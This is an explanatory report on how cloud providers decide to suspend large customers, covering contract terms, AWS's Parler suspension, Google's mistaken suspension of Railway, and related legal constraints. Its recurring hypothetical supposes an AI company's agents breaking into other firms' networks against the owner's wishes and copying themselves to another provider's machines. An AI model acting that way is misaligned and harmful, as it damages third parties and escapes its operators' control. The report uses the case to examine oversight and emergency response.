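# How cloud providers decide to suspend a major customer, and how emergency authorization works

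## What suspending a major cloud customer involves

In a cloud suspension, a provider disables some or all of the computing services a customer rents, but the contract and usually the customer's data remain. Providers suspend customers over unpaid bills, suspected fraud, prohibited material and attacks on other computers. Suspending a large company also cuts off people who depend on that company, so someone at the provider has to weigh the harm to them against the harm of leaving the services running, sometimes within hours.

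### Accounts, projects and subscriptions

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over the internet. Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a "shared pool of configurable computing resources" that customers can take up and release with very little contact with the provider's staff. A resource can be a virtual machine (a computer that exists in software and runs on the provider's hardware), a database, a network or a store of files. The provider owns the buildings and the machines, so it can switch off a customer's resources remotely. The very large providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers.

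AWS, Azure and Google Cloud each sort a customer's resources into containers with their own bills and access rights. AWS calls its container an account. Azure uses subscriptions, which Microsoft describes as the equivalent of AWS accounts. Google Cloud uses projects, and its *About resource hierarchy* places them beneath an "organization", which represents the whole company, with optional folders in between.

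Companies often hold several containers. Microsoft's *Describe Azure management infrastructure* suggests separate subscriptions for testing and live service, for different departments, and for workloads whose costs a company wants to track separately. A provider that decides to suspend such a company must still choose which containers to suspend. Hardly anyone notices if it suspends a test subscription, but suspending the one that holds the live service may take the company offline.

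### Disabling, suspending and terminating

The mildest measure is to disable a single resource, such as one machine that is sending out malware, and leave the rest of the customer's systems running. In its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), AWS told two members of the US Congress that it tries to disable only the specific resources that host prohibited material. The letter concerned Parler, a social network whose service AWS suspended in January 2021 over posts inciting violence.

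Suspending a whole account, project or subscription stops everything inside it, though the consequences vary by provider. The June 2026 version of the AWS Customer Agreement lets the company suspend "any portion or all" of its services immediately upon notice. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* say that Google shuts down the workloads in a suspended project, locks its users out, and marks the project for deletion after nine months. When Google suspends a billing account, it also suspends every resource attached to that account. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* says that a disabled subscription loses the use of its virtual machines, while its storage stays readable but accepts no changes. Microsoft permanently deletes the subscription after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type. These rules may also apply to a subscription disabled for abuse, but that is an inference, because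 most of the causes Microsoft lists are unpaid bills and exhausted credit.

Termination ends the contract and is normally slower than suspension. AWS may end its agreement with any customer for any reason on 30 days' notice. It may also terminate immediately if the problem that led to a suspension cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. After an ordinary termination, AWS promises not to remove the customer's content for 30 days, but that promise does not apply when AWS terminates for cause.

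A public announcement can leave unclear whether a provider has suspended an account, suspended only some services, or terminated the agreement. In its notice to Parler, AWS wrote that it planned to suspend "Parler's account". Three months later it told Congress that it had suspended only the services that made the site publicly available, and had terminated neither the account nor the agreement. It added that it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017. Parler's users saw a site that no longer loaded, which fits both descriptions.

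### Why a major customer is different

A major customer is one whose size, spending or public role makes the provider treat suspending it as an exceptional decision, partly because a suspension can also affect the customer's own users. Railway, which hosts software for other developers, lost its Google Cloud production account on May 19, 2026, when an automated action by Google wrongly suspended it along with many other accounts. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) put Railway's user count at 3 million.

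The damage spread beyond Google's own machines. Railway also ran workloads on AWS and on its own hardware, but according to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the system that told network traffic where to find those workloads ran on Google Cloud. When the stored copies of its directions expired, programs still running outside Google Cloud became unreachable. A Google employee looking at Railway's account probably could not have foreseen this.

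Large customers can often negotiate their contracts, while small ones accept the standard terms with a click. Leong (2024), in *What Is the Risk of Actually Losing Your Cloud Provider?*, written for clients of the research firm Gartner, rated sudden suspension as very unlikely but still advised executives to negotiate contracts that reduce the risk. The published AWS terms may therefore not apply to AWS's largest customers.

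Suspending a major customer can also put a lot of revenue at risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, rents computing from all three hyperscalers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to go public disclosed minimum payments it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity: $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amazon also holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and all three providers sell AI models that compete with Claude. A provider in that position has a strong financial reason to hesitate before suspending the customer, and if it did suspend, outsiders would have grounds to wonder whether it was acting against a rival.

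In the cases that have come to light, small customers get less attention. agwa.name's *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*, by the owner of a small firm that manages website security certificates, describes how Google restored access after a series of automated emails, the last of which took seven hours to arrive, and never gave a reason for the suspension. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC, reached its Google account manager directly, and regained access to its account at 22:29. Being a substantial customer did not protect Railway from the mistaken suspension, but it seems to have helped a great deal in getting the account back.

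### Who has a say

Four groups inside a provider have an interest in the decision. The trust and safety team receives abuse reports and enforces the acceptable use policy, the published rules on what customers may not do. Its role is to protect the public and other customers from misuse of the service. The legal department protects the provider from breaching its contract or breaking the law, whether by suspending the customer or by failing to do so. Security incident command, set up under one incident commander for the length of an emergency, protects the provider's systems and the customers who share them. Senior executives protect the company as a whole, including its revenue, reputation and relations with governments.

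The public documents have the most detail on the first group. AWS has said that its Trust & Safety team reviews abuse reports and may suspend resources. Google Cloud describes a dedicated team of engineers and security experts who try not to disrupt customers' critical work when they intervene. Neither company has published a customer size or spending level above which someone more senior makes the decision.

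In a hypothetical case, an AI company rents tens of thousands of chips from a large cloud provider to run agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. At 2 a.m., two unrelated businesses tell the provider that somebody is breaking into their networks and attach logs that point to the AI company's machines. The engineer on duty can probably confirm where the traffic comes from.

Finding out why is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how computing providers could help enforce AI rules, found that providers have billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model, but providers can't learn finer details without access to the customer's code and data. To the engineer, a thief with a stolen password, a security test that the two businesses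 had agreed to and forgotten, and an AI system acting against its owner's wishes could all look much the same.

Providers have a fairly clear right to suspend a customer. AWS may do so immediately when a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". Google tells customers that it might suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency security issue, and Google Cloud applies its acceptable use policy to the AI agents that customers run. Heim and colleagues say a provider acting as an enforcer could also disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine.

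These texts give the power to a company, but only a few people are on shift at 2 a.m., and it may be unclear which of them can stop the workload. The engineer may have the technical means but no permission. A trust-and-safety analyst may have permission for ordinary accounts and be unsure whether it covers this one. An incident commander can take charge only after somebody declares an incident, and the executive who has a relationship with the customer's chief executive is asleep. Some organizations prepare for this with a break-glass procedure, which lets staff bypass normal approval in an emergency and answer for it afterwards. The engineer might also look for a smaller step, such as blocking outbound traffic from the offending machines. That would avoid cutting off the AI company's users, but it works only if the engineer has identified the right machines and the agents cannot continue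 from others.

### Five steps, from detection to restoration

Splitting a case like this into steps makes it possible to ask where the time goes.

| Step | Begins when | Ends when | In the 2 a.m. case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harmful activity starts | The provider receives the first sign of it | From the first break-in to the two reports |
| Assessment | The provider receives the first sign | Staff have enough evidence to act | Matching the logs to the customer's machines and ruling out innocent explanations |
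| Decision | Staff have enough evidence to act | An authorized person orders the suspension | Finding someone with the authority, and getting a yes |
| Execution | The authorized person gives the order | The customer's workloads have stopped | Shutting down the machines, or the whole account |
| Restoration | The provider orders the suspension lifted | The customer's services work again | Bringing the AI company back once it has fixed the fault |

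The length of the third step is the decision time, and the length of the fourth is the execution time.

The line between assessment and decision is the hardest to draw, because staff must judge when they have enough evidence, and those who are nervous about a large customer can always ask for one more log file. Their reluctance to decide then looks like thoroughness. In the Parler case, AWS began receiving abuse reports in November 2020, sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts over several weeks, and set the suspension for 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 10, 2021. Outsiders cannot tell when AWS had enough evidence, so they cannot tell how much of the wait was decision time. Execution time is also hard to measure in this case, because AWS announced the suspension in advance and chose the hour. A gap between order and shutdown can be a courtesy to the customer, unrelated to technical difficulty.

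An automated suspension almost eliminates the middle stages in the table. If software suspended Railway without a person approving that case, the decision was made earlier, when somebody at Google approved the rule the software applied. This saves time when the rule is right, but it leaves nobody in a position to catch a mistake before the machines stop.

Restoration begins with the order to lift the suspension, so it doesn't include any time the customer spends appealing. It can still take much longer than the customer expects. Khanduri and De Arkland recorded that when Railway regained access to its account at 22:29, every machine was still stopped and the disks were unreachable. The disks were ready by 23:54 and traffic flowed again at 01:38, but Railway did not declare the incident resolved until 07:58, more than nine hours after Google restored its access.

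### What the public evidence covers

No hyperscaler publishes its internal rules for approving the suspension of a large customer. Outsiders know about them only from letters to legislators, court filings, company statements and incident reports, usually written to defend a decision or explain a failure.

AWS's letter to Congress does not identify who made the final decision on Parler. When legislators asked, AWS replied that the decision followed the Trust & Safety team's abuse review process. It answered "No" when they asked whether company leadership had decided outside the standard process. Asked whether political or media advisers had contributed, it said only that the process "includes various internal employees". If these answers are accurate, executives did not override the process, but they may have taken part in it. The letter names no individual or rank and is signed by the team.

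Google also gave few details in 2018, after it switched off, without warning, the systems a customer used to monitor wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries. It promised a second human review before suspending newer customers and, as Tech Monitor reported, five days' notice for those with an established payment history. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, it would also stop automatic fraud-based suspensions of established customers who paid offline. Google said in the same announcement that it was "modifying who has authority to suspend an account", but did not name who had held that authority or who would hold it next. Eight years later, an automated action suspended Railway. Google had published no explanation when InfoQ covered the outage, so it is unclear whether the 2018 promises had lapsed or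 had never applied to that type of action.

Incident reports give the most precise times, but a customer can record only what happens on its own side, and even those times need checking. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, yet their timeline has Railway's monitoring failing at 22:10 and its engineers identifying the suspension as the cause at 22:19. Court filings can reveal internal messages that companies would not volunteer, but each side chooses what to show the judge.

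The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. The public doesn't hear about a customer that accepts a suspension, fixes the problem and says nothing, or about a provider that correctly decides overnight to wait until morning.

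## How a trust-and-safety team takes an abuse case to suspension

Most abuse cases at a cloud provider begin with an outsider's complaint and end when the customer removes whatever prompted it. Providers reserve suspension for the few that don't end this way. AWS described its process in a letter of April 15, 2021, in which its Trust & Safety team answered 33 questions from Senator Mike Lee and Congressman Ken Buck about the suspension of Parler. AWS wrote the letter to defend a decision it had already made, so it probably makes the process look more orderly than it usually is. AWS's help pages have since added some details, and Parler's lawsuit produced accounts from both sides of how the process worked in one large case.

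### The ordinary route

Anyone can report abuse to AWS, customer or not. The company's *Abuse reporting FAQs* asks people reporting a break-in attempt for the times, the network addresses on both ends, and log extracts showing how intense the activity was and how long it lasted. AWS accepts reports by web form or email and has no interface for other companies' software to file them directly.

A member of the team then reviews the report and works out which customer is responsible. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, one clue is which network address was active when the reported activity happened. AWS told the legislators that no algorithm drives this review. Staff weigh the nature of the reported content, the customer's history of abuse, and its ability and willingness to find and remove prohibited material.

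AWS then emails a notice with a copy of the complaint to the customer's registered contacts. The customer can fix the problem or argue that there isn't one. AWS warns that it might block the customer's resources or suspend the account if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours. A customer that needs longer can ask for an extension and give a reason, though AWS describes extensions as exceptional.

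If a customer pays for the Enterprise or Unified Operations support plan, Trust & Safety also sends the notice to the customer's account team, the AWS staff who look after that customer. The account team can help the customer answer, but the case stays with Trust & Safety.

If a customer is "unable or unwilling" to deal with the problem, Trust & Safety may suspend, using the least invasive measure it can. A customer that objects writes back to the same team. When Lee and Buck asked whether anyone independent heard appeals, AWS replied that the team considers information from both the customer and the complainant, and that all its members are AWS employees.

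AWS handled thousands of abuse reports this way in 2020 and took action against content or resources in about 75 accounts. It's hard to compute a rate of action from these figures because several reports can concern the same customer, a customer can hold several accounts, and the 75 leaves out spam, malware and phishing. Malware is closer to an emergency than most prohibited content, so the letter has the most detail on the cases that can usually wait for a reply. AWS also said it had terminated no customer over content since 2017, which is consistent with this because disabling a resource normally settles the matter.

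### The faster track

For certain illegal content, AWS can act without advance warning and notify the customer as it does so. Its one example is child sexual abuse material reported by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. A reviewer has little to weigh in these cases because the material is illegal whoever hosts it, and the report comes from an organization that specializes in recognizing it. AWS did not tell the legislators what else qualifies or how quickly the team acts.

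Software can act even faster when it only has to refuse one request. On Amazon Bedrock, its service for using AI models, AWS automatically blocks any request containing an image that appears to be child sexual abuse material, and may report it to the authorities. When automated detection finds other suspected violations on Bedrock, AWS follows a process much closer to the ordinary one and may email the customer to ask how it is using the service.

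### Parler, November 2020 to January 2021

Parler had been an AWS customer since June 2018. By January 2021 it had more than 15 million accounts, according to its chief executive's sworn statement, *Declaration of John Matze, Jr* (Matze, 2021). It sued AWS on January 11, hours after its site went offline, and within two days both sides had given the court their accounts. AWS gave its account in *Opposition to Parler LLC's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). Parler relied on Matze's statement and on *Declaration of Amy Peikoff* (Peikoff, 2021), by its chief policy officer, who had dealt with the abuse notices.

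| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2020 | AWS sends Parler examples of violent posts and asks whether they break Parler's own rules | AWS, Peikoff |
| November 19 | Parler replies that it has referred one example to its "regular contact for investigation" | AWS |
| December 19 | AWS sends its last specific examples for almost three weeks | Peikoff |
| January 6, 2021 | Rioters storm the US Capitol. AWS forwards a general complaint with no examples, and Parler offers a call | Peikoff |
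| January 7 | AWS replies that the complaint was for information and that Parler can consider it "resolved" | Peikoff |
| January 8 | AWS sends new examples and speaks to Parler's executives | AWS, Peikoff |
| January 9 | After another call, AWS gives notice that it will suspend the account | AWS |
| January 10 | Parler asks AWS to reconsider. The suspension is due at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time | Peikoff, AWS |

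AWS told the court that it had reported more than 100 further posts over the seven weeks after its first message. That total is compatible with the gap Peikoff described from December 19 to January 8, because the reports need not have been evenly spaced. Peikoff said that she and her staff dealt with flagged posts as soon as possible. AWS said that removals came late or only after reminders, and its notice complained that much of the material was still up.

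The most awkward document for AWS is an email it sent on January 7, two days before it announced the suspension, telling Parler to treat a complaint about violent content as closed. Peikoff took this to mean that AWS saw no continuing problem, and she pointed out that AWS had not previously told Parler it was in breach. An employee probably closed one ticket without taking a view on Parler's standing as a customer. That doesn't help AWS much, because Parler could only go by the messages it received, and none of them mentioned suspension until January 8.

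The situation changed quickly between the two emails. AWS said that posts encouraging violence grew rapidly after the riot. On January 8, Twitter banned President Trump, new users poured into Parler, and the site was barely usable for about seven hours. Parler's backlog of reported posts reached roughly 26,000, which AWS cited as evidence that Parler could not control its content. Matze and Peikoff replied that the backlog had built up during those seven hours. Peikoff said that the volunteer and paid "jurors" who judged reported posts had cut it to about 1,000 by the end of January 10. If they are right, AWS was judging Parler partly on the effects of a temporary disruption.

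AWS was worried about the following two weeks, though, and a shrinking backlog would not have resolved that concern. *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler* (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021) quotes an Amazon executive's sworn statement that, with the presidential inauguration approaching, "we had real concern about this content leading to more violence." On the calls, Parler proposed using volunteers to search for violent posts. In its notice, AWS rejected that plan as unworkable because the posts were multiplying so quickly.

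While the abuse team was sending examples, other AWS employees were trying to sell Parler more services. Matze described a September offer of financing through a program for startups and a sales approach in mid-December. On December 16 a technical account manager, the AWS employee who advises a customer on its systems, wrote sympathetically to Parler about the abuse reports and mentioned another customer that used to receive more than a dozen a day. The sales staff and the abuse team were probably working separately, and the account manager's goodwill probably had no bearing on the case, although Matze presented these contacts as a sign that AWS was content with Parler. The email suggests that a customer can receive many reports for a long time without losing its service.

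The case took 53 days from the first examples to the suspension notice. AWS spent most of that time assessing the case or waiting for Parler to improve. If AWS considered suspension only after the riot, it decided in about three days. It then gave Parler at least 24 hours before the shutdown and promised to preserve its data and help it move to other servers.

Parler appealed on its last day. On the afternoon of January 10, Peikoff wrote that Parler would start running software that evening to hide posts that seemed to incite violence until a juror had cleared them. She asked AWS to watch the results over the coming days. Trust & Safety replied a few hours later and offered a call. Matze said that he spoke to several AWS staff shortly before the shutdown and that they were determined to end the relationship permanently. (He dated the call to Sunday, January 11, but Sunday was the 10th.) Parler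 went offline that night. AWS later insisted that it had not terminated Parler, and a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service.

AWS had left some services running, in line with its least-invasive rule. According to Matze, one of them was Route 53, which directs internet traffic to a website's servers, and it pointed attackers to Parler's backup data centers until AWS switched it off on January 11. Nobody else in the case confirmed this, but it's a plausible risk of a partial suspension, because whoever chooses which services to leave on has to know how they work together.

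### Who decided

In its answers to Lee and Buck, AWS ruled out a decision by leadership outside the team's process, but it did not rule out a senior executive approving the decision within that process. The phrase "various internal employees" could include lawyers, press officers and vice presidents. When the legislators asked who had set Parler's deadline for fixing the problems, AWS again referred to the process and named nobody.

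The court papers don't settle it either. AWS submitted statements from two people it called Amazon Executive 1 and Amazon Executive 2. *Defendant Amazon Web Services, Inc.'s Motion to Seal* (2021) asked the judge to keep their names and job titles secret because Parler users had threatened to kill Amazon employees. Some users had also published personal information about AWS's lawyers. These threats may also explain why AWS named nobody in its letter three months later, so the missing names are weak evidence that AWS was hiding a senior person's role.

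The first executive, who worked on customer relationships, described helping to negotiate a deal with Twitter in AWS's *Declaration of Amazon Executive 1* (2021), denied that AWS and Twitter had ever discussed Parler, and did not say who ordered the suspension. The second gave the history of the abuse reports and the calls, including the remark about "real concern" that Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch quoted. If the second executive was on the calls, then someone AWS regards as an executive was involved before the notice went out. But the "we" in that account may mean the company, and AWS could well use the word "executive" for the head of Trust & Safety.

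Matze said that AWS's technical support staff stopped helping Parler with its overload at about 4 p.m. Pacific time on January 8, the day before the notice. If so, someone may already have told other parts of the company to stop helping, though it was also late on a Friday afternoon. Matze believed that AWS acted partly to deny Trump a large platform, and described the AWS representative assigned to him as a Biden supporter. He offered no evidence that this person had any part in the decision.

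Most likely, Trust & Safety ran the case and wrote the notice, and more senior people knew beforehand and could have stopped it. It would be odd if they hadn't known, since Apple and Google were also cutting ties with Parler that week. It is unknown whether anyone above the team had to approve the suspension.

### What providers have said since

AWS's description of its process has barely changed since 2021. That September, Reuters reported that Amazon planned to take a more proactive approach to finding content that broke its rules. Dawn's version of the story, *Amazon to remove content that violates rules from cloud service*, quotes an AWS spokesperson who called the report wrong and said the team had "no plans to change its policies or processes". Reuters stood by its report. A week earlier, AWS had taken down an Islamic State propaganda website after *The Washington Post* contacted Amazon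 about it. A reporter's question may therefore start a case, as a victim's abuse form does, or speed one up.

In October 2024, AWS opened a public Trust & Safety Center with advice for people who report abuse and customers who receive notices (AWS, 2024). Its current account of how a case reaches suspension repeats the letter to Congress almost word for word. One small difference is that AWS said in 2021 that customers resolved "the majority" of abuse cases by removing the material, and now says they resolve "many". The European Union's Digital Services Act requires AWS to publish a yearly account of how it handles illegal content. AWS published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), covering 2025, in February.

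Google's most specific promises about human review date from 2018, when it also promised new training for the staff who review flagged accounts. The promises followed a complaint from a customer who, 9to5Google reported, had faced deletion of an entire project unless it fixed the alleged violation within three business days. InfoQ reported that Google gave no advance notice when it mistakenly suspended Railway in 2026. Microsoft's rules on disabled Azure subscriptions don't explain how staff decide to disable one.

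### Where this route is too slow

The ordinary route works well for a customer that hosts something it shouldn't, reads the provider's emails and can remove the material itself. Repeated notices give such a customer a fair chance to do so, and they give the provider dated examples to use if the customer sues. Parler did sue, but it didn't deny that some of the posts broke the rules.

This process works much less well when the harm grows by the minute. In the 2 a.m. case, the two businesses under attack would fill in a form and receive an automated confirmation, and AWS makes no promise about how long an investigation takes. If the team followed its usual steps, it would then email the AI company's contacts, who may be asleep, and give them up to a day to answer, during which an AI agent could break into many networks.

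AWS's contract doesn't require it to wait out the 24 hours, which is a deadline for the customer, and staff may well move faster when an attack is under way. But AWS has not said whether a live attack qualifies for the faster track, and an analyst who has handled mostly ordinary cases may hesitate to skip the notice for such a large customer.

The test of whether a customer is able and willing to fix the problem would also be hard to apply. It took two calls and a written plan to establish Parler's position, which was still in dispute when its service was shut off. An AI company whose agents were acting against its wishes would be willing to stop them, and might sincerely promise to do so within the hour. Trust & Safety would have to judge whether the company still controlled its system, probably with less technical information than the company had. If an analyst accepted the promise and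 it proved wrong, the agents would have an hour in which they could copy themselves to another provider's machines.

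## What lawyers check before a large account is cut off

An analyst who wants to suspend the AI company in the 2 a.m. case without waiting for its reply would probably call a lawyer first. The hyperscalers don't publish their lawyers' checklists, but their contracts and a few disputes show what the lawyer would need to know. This includes whether the contract allows suspension now, what notice the provider owes, whether this customer signed different terms, whether any law forbids or requires suspension, and what evidence to keep.

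### Whether the contract allows it now

The standard terms of all three hyperscalers allow immediate suspension, though on different grounds. For AWS, the lawyer would read the customer agreement and the service terms, which AWS (2026) updated in May. Google's rules are in its terms of service, which Google Cloud (2025) revised in October. Further revisions in September and October 2026 added grounds for suspension but kept the 24 hours that customers get to correct an ordinary violation. Microsoft's rules are in the Product Terms for its online services, which include Azure.

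| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Two business days to remove prohibited content | 24 hours to correct the violation | "Reasonable notice", with no fixed length |
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Security risk to AWS or any third party, possible harm to other customers, possible liability or fraud, material breach | Protecting Google's services or other customers, suspected unauthorized access, legal compliance, breach of the restrictions on use | Microsoft believes that immediate suspension is required |
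| Notice in an emergency | At the moment of suspension | None beforehand. Google gives its reasons if the customer asks | None beforehand |
| How much the provider may suspend | Any portion or all of the services | Any part or all of the services | Only as much as is reasonably necessary |

AWS would have firm grounds to suspend the account in the 2 a.m. case. The two businesses under attack are third parties, and AWS holds customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it. The lawyer therefore doesn't need to know whether a thief, a tester or an AI agent is behind the traffic. AWS must "reasonably determine" that there is a risk, which is easier than proving who caused it. The clause on material breach was unchanged in the August 2026 version, according to *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes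 to companies' terms.

Google's emergency clause looks narrower because it protects Google and its customers, and the two businesses may not be customers. But Google may also suspend immediately if a customer breaches the restrictions on use, which include a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Google could therefore suspend a customer immediately for a violation that another clause gives the customer 24 hours to fix. A customer could argue that this makes the 24-hour period meaningless, and courts usually try to give every clause some effect. Google probably has the stronger case, since the emergency clause begins by overriding the 24-hour clause.

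In October 2026 Google extended its restrictions to customers' use of AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *google cloud terms*. That should make it harder for a customer to argue that it isn't responsible for an agent's behavior. But Google defines "AI Agent" in a separate document, so the lawyer would have to check whether the term covers agents that the customer built and runs on rented chips. The September revision lets Google suspend a customer that pays by a delayed method, such as a bank transfer, if Google reasonably determines that the customer might not pay (ConductAtlas, 2026).

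Microsoft bans any attempt to gain unauthorized access to a device or network, but it doesn't list emergencies and decides for itself when a violation needs immediate action. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June Microsoft added bans on scraping data, getting around limits on its programming interfaces, and extracting the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Microsoft described the change as a clarification.

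### What notice the provider owes

AWS has to give notice when it suspends a customer, but an email counts as received when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email". An analyst could satisfy the requirement with one message to an address that nobody reads at night. Google doesn't have to give notice in an emergency. If the customer asks, it must explain the suspension as soon as is reasonably possible, unless the law prohibits it. Microsoft may post a notice in the service's own web portal.

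A careful lawyer might hesitate over AWS's service terms, which give customers two business days to remove prohibited content. After that, AWS may suspend services only to the extent that it can't disable the content itself. Under AWS's customer agreement, the service terms take precedence if the two conflict, and content includes software. The AI company could therefore argue that its agents were prohibited content and that AWS owed it two business days to remove them.

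AWS would answer first that its service terms let it act without notice against illegal content and content that may threaten its services, provided it tells the customer promptly afterwards. It would also answer that the suspension clause covers how a customer uses the service, which is separate from what the customer stores there. These answers are probably good enough when agents are breaking into other companies' networks. They are weaker for borderline material that will harm nobody in the next two days, but in that case AWS can wait.

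All three companies may suspend only part of a customer's service, so notice and scope affect each other. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) lets the company disable any "content or resource" that breaks the rules. If the engineer can identify the machines attacking the two businesses, stopping only those machines would give the AI company much less to complain about and is roughly what Microsoft's terms would require.

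### What the Parler case settled

Parler's lawsuit tested the difference between suspending a customer and terminating its contract. Parler argued that AWS had in effect terminated the contract, which gave Parler 30 days to fix a material breach. AWS replied that it had only suspended the account, and that it could have terminated the contract immediately in any case. On January 21, 2021, ten days after Parler sued, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service.

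The judge found that Parler had relied on the contract's 30-day clause and ignored the next one, which let AWS terminate immediately, without giving Parler a chance to fix the problem, whenever AWS had the right to suspend. Parler had not denied that it was in breach when AWS acted. The judge also gave less weight to Parler's claim of irreparable harm because Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of it. She rejected the idea that the public interest favored making AWS host violent posts so soon after the Capitol riot.

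This was a ruling on a request for emergency relief, so the judge decided only that Parler was unlikely to win. Parler came back online in February with another host. In March it dropped the federal case and filed a new one in Washington state court, so the federal court never reached a final decision on the contract.

A lawyer should be careful about relying on the ruling, because AWS has since changed the terms in customers' favor. In January 2021 AWS could suspend a customer for any breach and then terminate immediately. It now needs a material breach, and its judgment has to be reasonable. If the problem can be fixed, AWS must also wait 30 days after the suspension before terminating for cause. Google has moved the other way. According to ConductAtlas, Google's September revision also lets it terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach can't be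 cured.

The right to suspend an account quickly is as strong as it was when AWS suspended Parler in 2021, and it is the right a provider needs in a 2 a.m. emergency. AWS would find it harder now than in 2021 to end its relationship with the customer the next morning.

### Whether the customer signed something different

All of this describes the standard terms, which may not apply to a major customer. Google's online terms do not apply to a customer that signed an offline agreement for the same account. If the AI company negotiated its contract, the lawyer has to find the signed document and any amendments before relying on the table.

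A special agreement can substantially change a provider's suspension terms. Under the terms that AWS (2020) offered to US federal agencies, AWS could still suspend an agency's account immediately, but it had to send written notice to the agency's contracting officer, work with that officer on a fix, and restore the account promptly once the problem was gone. The security clause covered risks to AWS and its other customers but did not mention outside third parties. If an agency's machines were attacking an outsider, AWS could still have stopped them, but its lawyers would have needed to cite a breach of the acceptable use policy, which was a separate ground, rather than the security clause.

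Related companies can link their AWS accounts, but one company benefits from another's negotiated terms only if the AWS entity that serves it also signed the agreement. Two accounts that look like one customer to an engineer may therefore have different contracts.

The lawyer would also want to know what a mistaken suspension would cost the provider. The standard terms of AWS and Google Cloud exclude a customer's lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. That cap is trivial for a small firm but could be many billions of dollars for a customer as large as Anthropic, though the customer would still have to prove losses of a kind the contract allows. For customers in the European Union, AWS's cap does not cover gross negligence or willful misconduct. Because a suspension is always deliberate, a European customer that thought AWS had acted in bad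 faith would probably try to use this exception to avoid the cap.

### Laws that require or forbid suspension

Some laws give a provider reason to cut a customer off. US copyright law shields a host from liability for its customers' infringement only if the host terminates repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and both AWS and Google promise to do so. In the European Union, a host that learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Sanctions are harder for a lawyer, because the provider may be unable to serve a sanctioned customer even if that customer has done nothing wrong on its systems.

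On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. On July 22 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, saying Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without warning, even though its licenses were fully paid for. It said Microsoft had acted solely on its own interpretation of EU sanctions, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, and its lawyers informed the court. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission.

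Microsoft has not published its legal reasoning. EU sanctions of this type bar companies within the EU's jurisdiction from making funds or "economic resources" available to a listed company, and it is debatable whether workplace email counts as an economic resource. The lawyers may have suspended first because breaking sanctions can bring heavy penalties, and then found an interpretation or an assurance that let them reverse the decision. If so, Microsoft treated suspension as the cautious choice, though it was risky for a refiner that ran a large share of India's refining capacity.

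Microsoft's published terms were not much help here either. They let it end a service in a country where regulation makes the service too difficult to offer, but the sanctions applied to one company, and they came from the EU, not India. AWS and Google have clauses that fit better. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government request, and Google may do so if it reasonably believes that continuing would break the law. Neither clause answers the difficult question in the Nayara case, which was whether the law applied at all. (Direct orders from governments raise further problems, and a later section covers them.)

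### Banks, hospitals and critical suppliers

Few laws forbid suspension outright, and those that do mostly protect particular kinds of customer, such as US hospitals. The US Department of Health and Human Services has said that a contractor holding a hospital's patient records may not block the hospital's access to them, for instance to force payment of a disputed bill. A suspension that leaves storage readable, as disabling an Azure subscription does, would be easier to defend than one that locks the hospital out, as Google's project suspension does.

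The providers' contracts give hospitals little protection. Microsoft requires its customers to design their systems so that an interruption doesn't endanger people, and Google forbids customers to use its services for high-risk activities. If patients were harmed after a suspension, the provider would cite those clauses, which might protect it in court. Its lawyers should still look for a narrower measure because of the potential harm to patients.

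More rules apply to banks, though they were written mainly for outages and orderly exits. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. That November, EU supervisors named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among 19 critical technology suppliers, which put them under direct oversight. When a supplier's service supports a bank's critical functions, the contract must provide a transition period at the end, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. DORA does not specifically ban suspending a bank whose systems are attacking other people, but a suspension lasting weeks would start to look like a termination without the required transition.

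Since January 1, 2025, the UK has had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A designated supplier must manage and report incidents that seriously disrupt its services to financial firms, and must prepare for an orderly termination of those services. The rules exist mainly because one supplier's failure could hit many firms at once, so they are not well suited to the deliberate suspension of a single bank. A lawyer would probably want to tell the regulators about such a suspension even if the rules did not clearly require a report.

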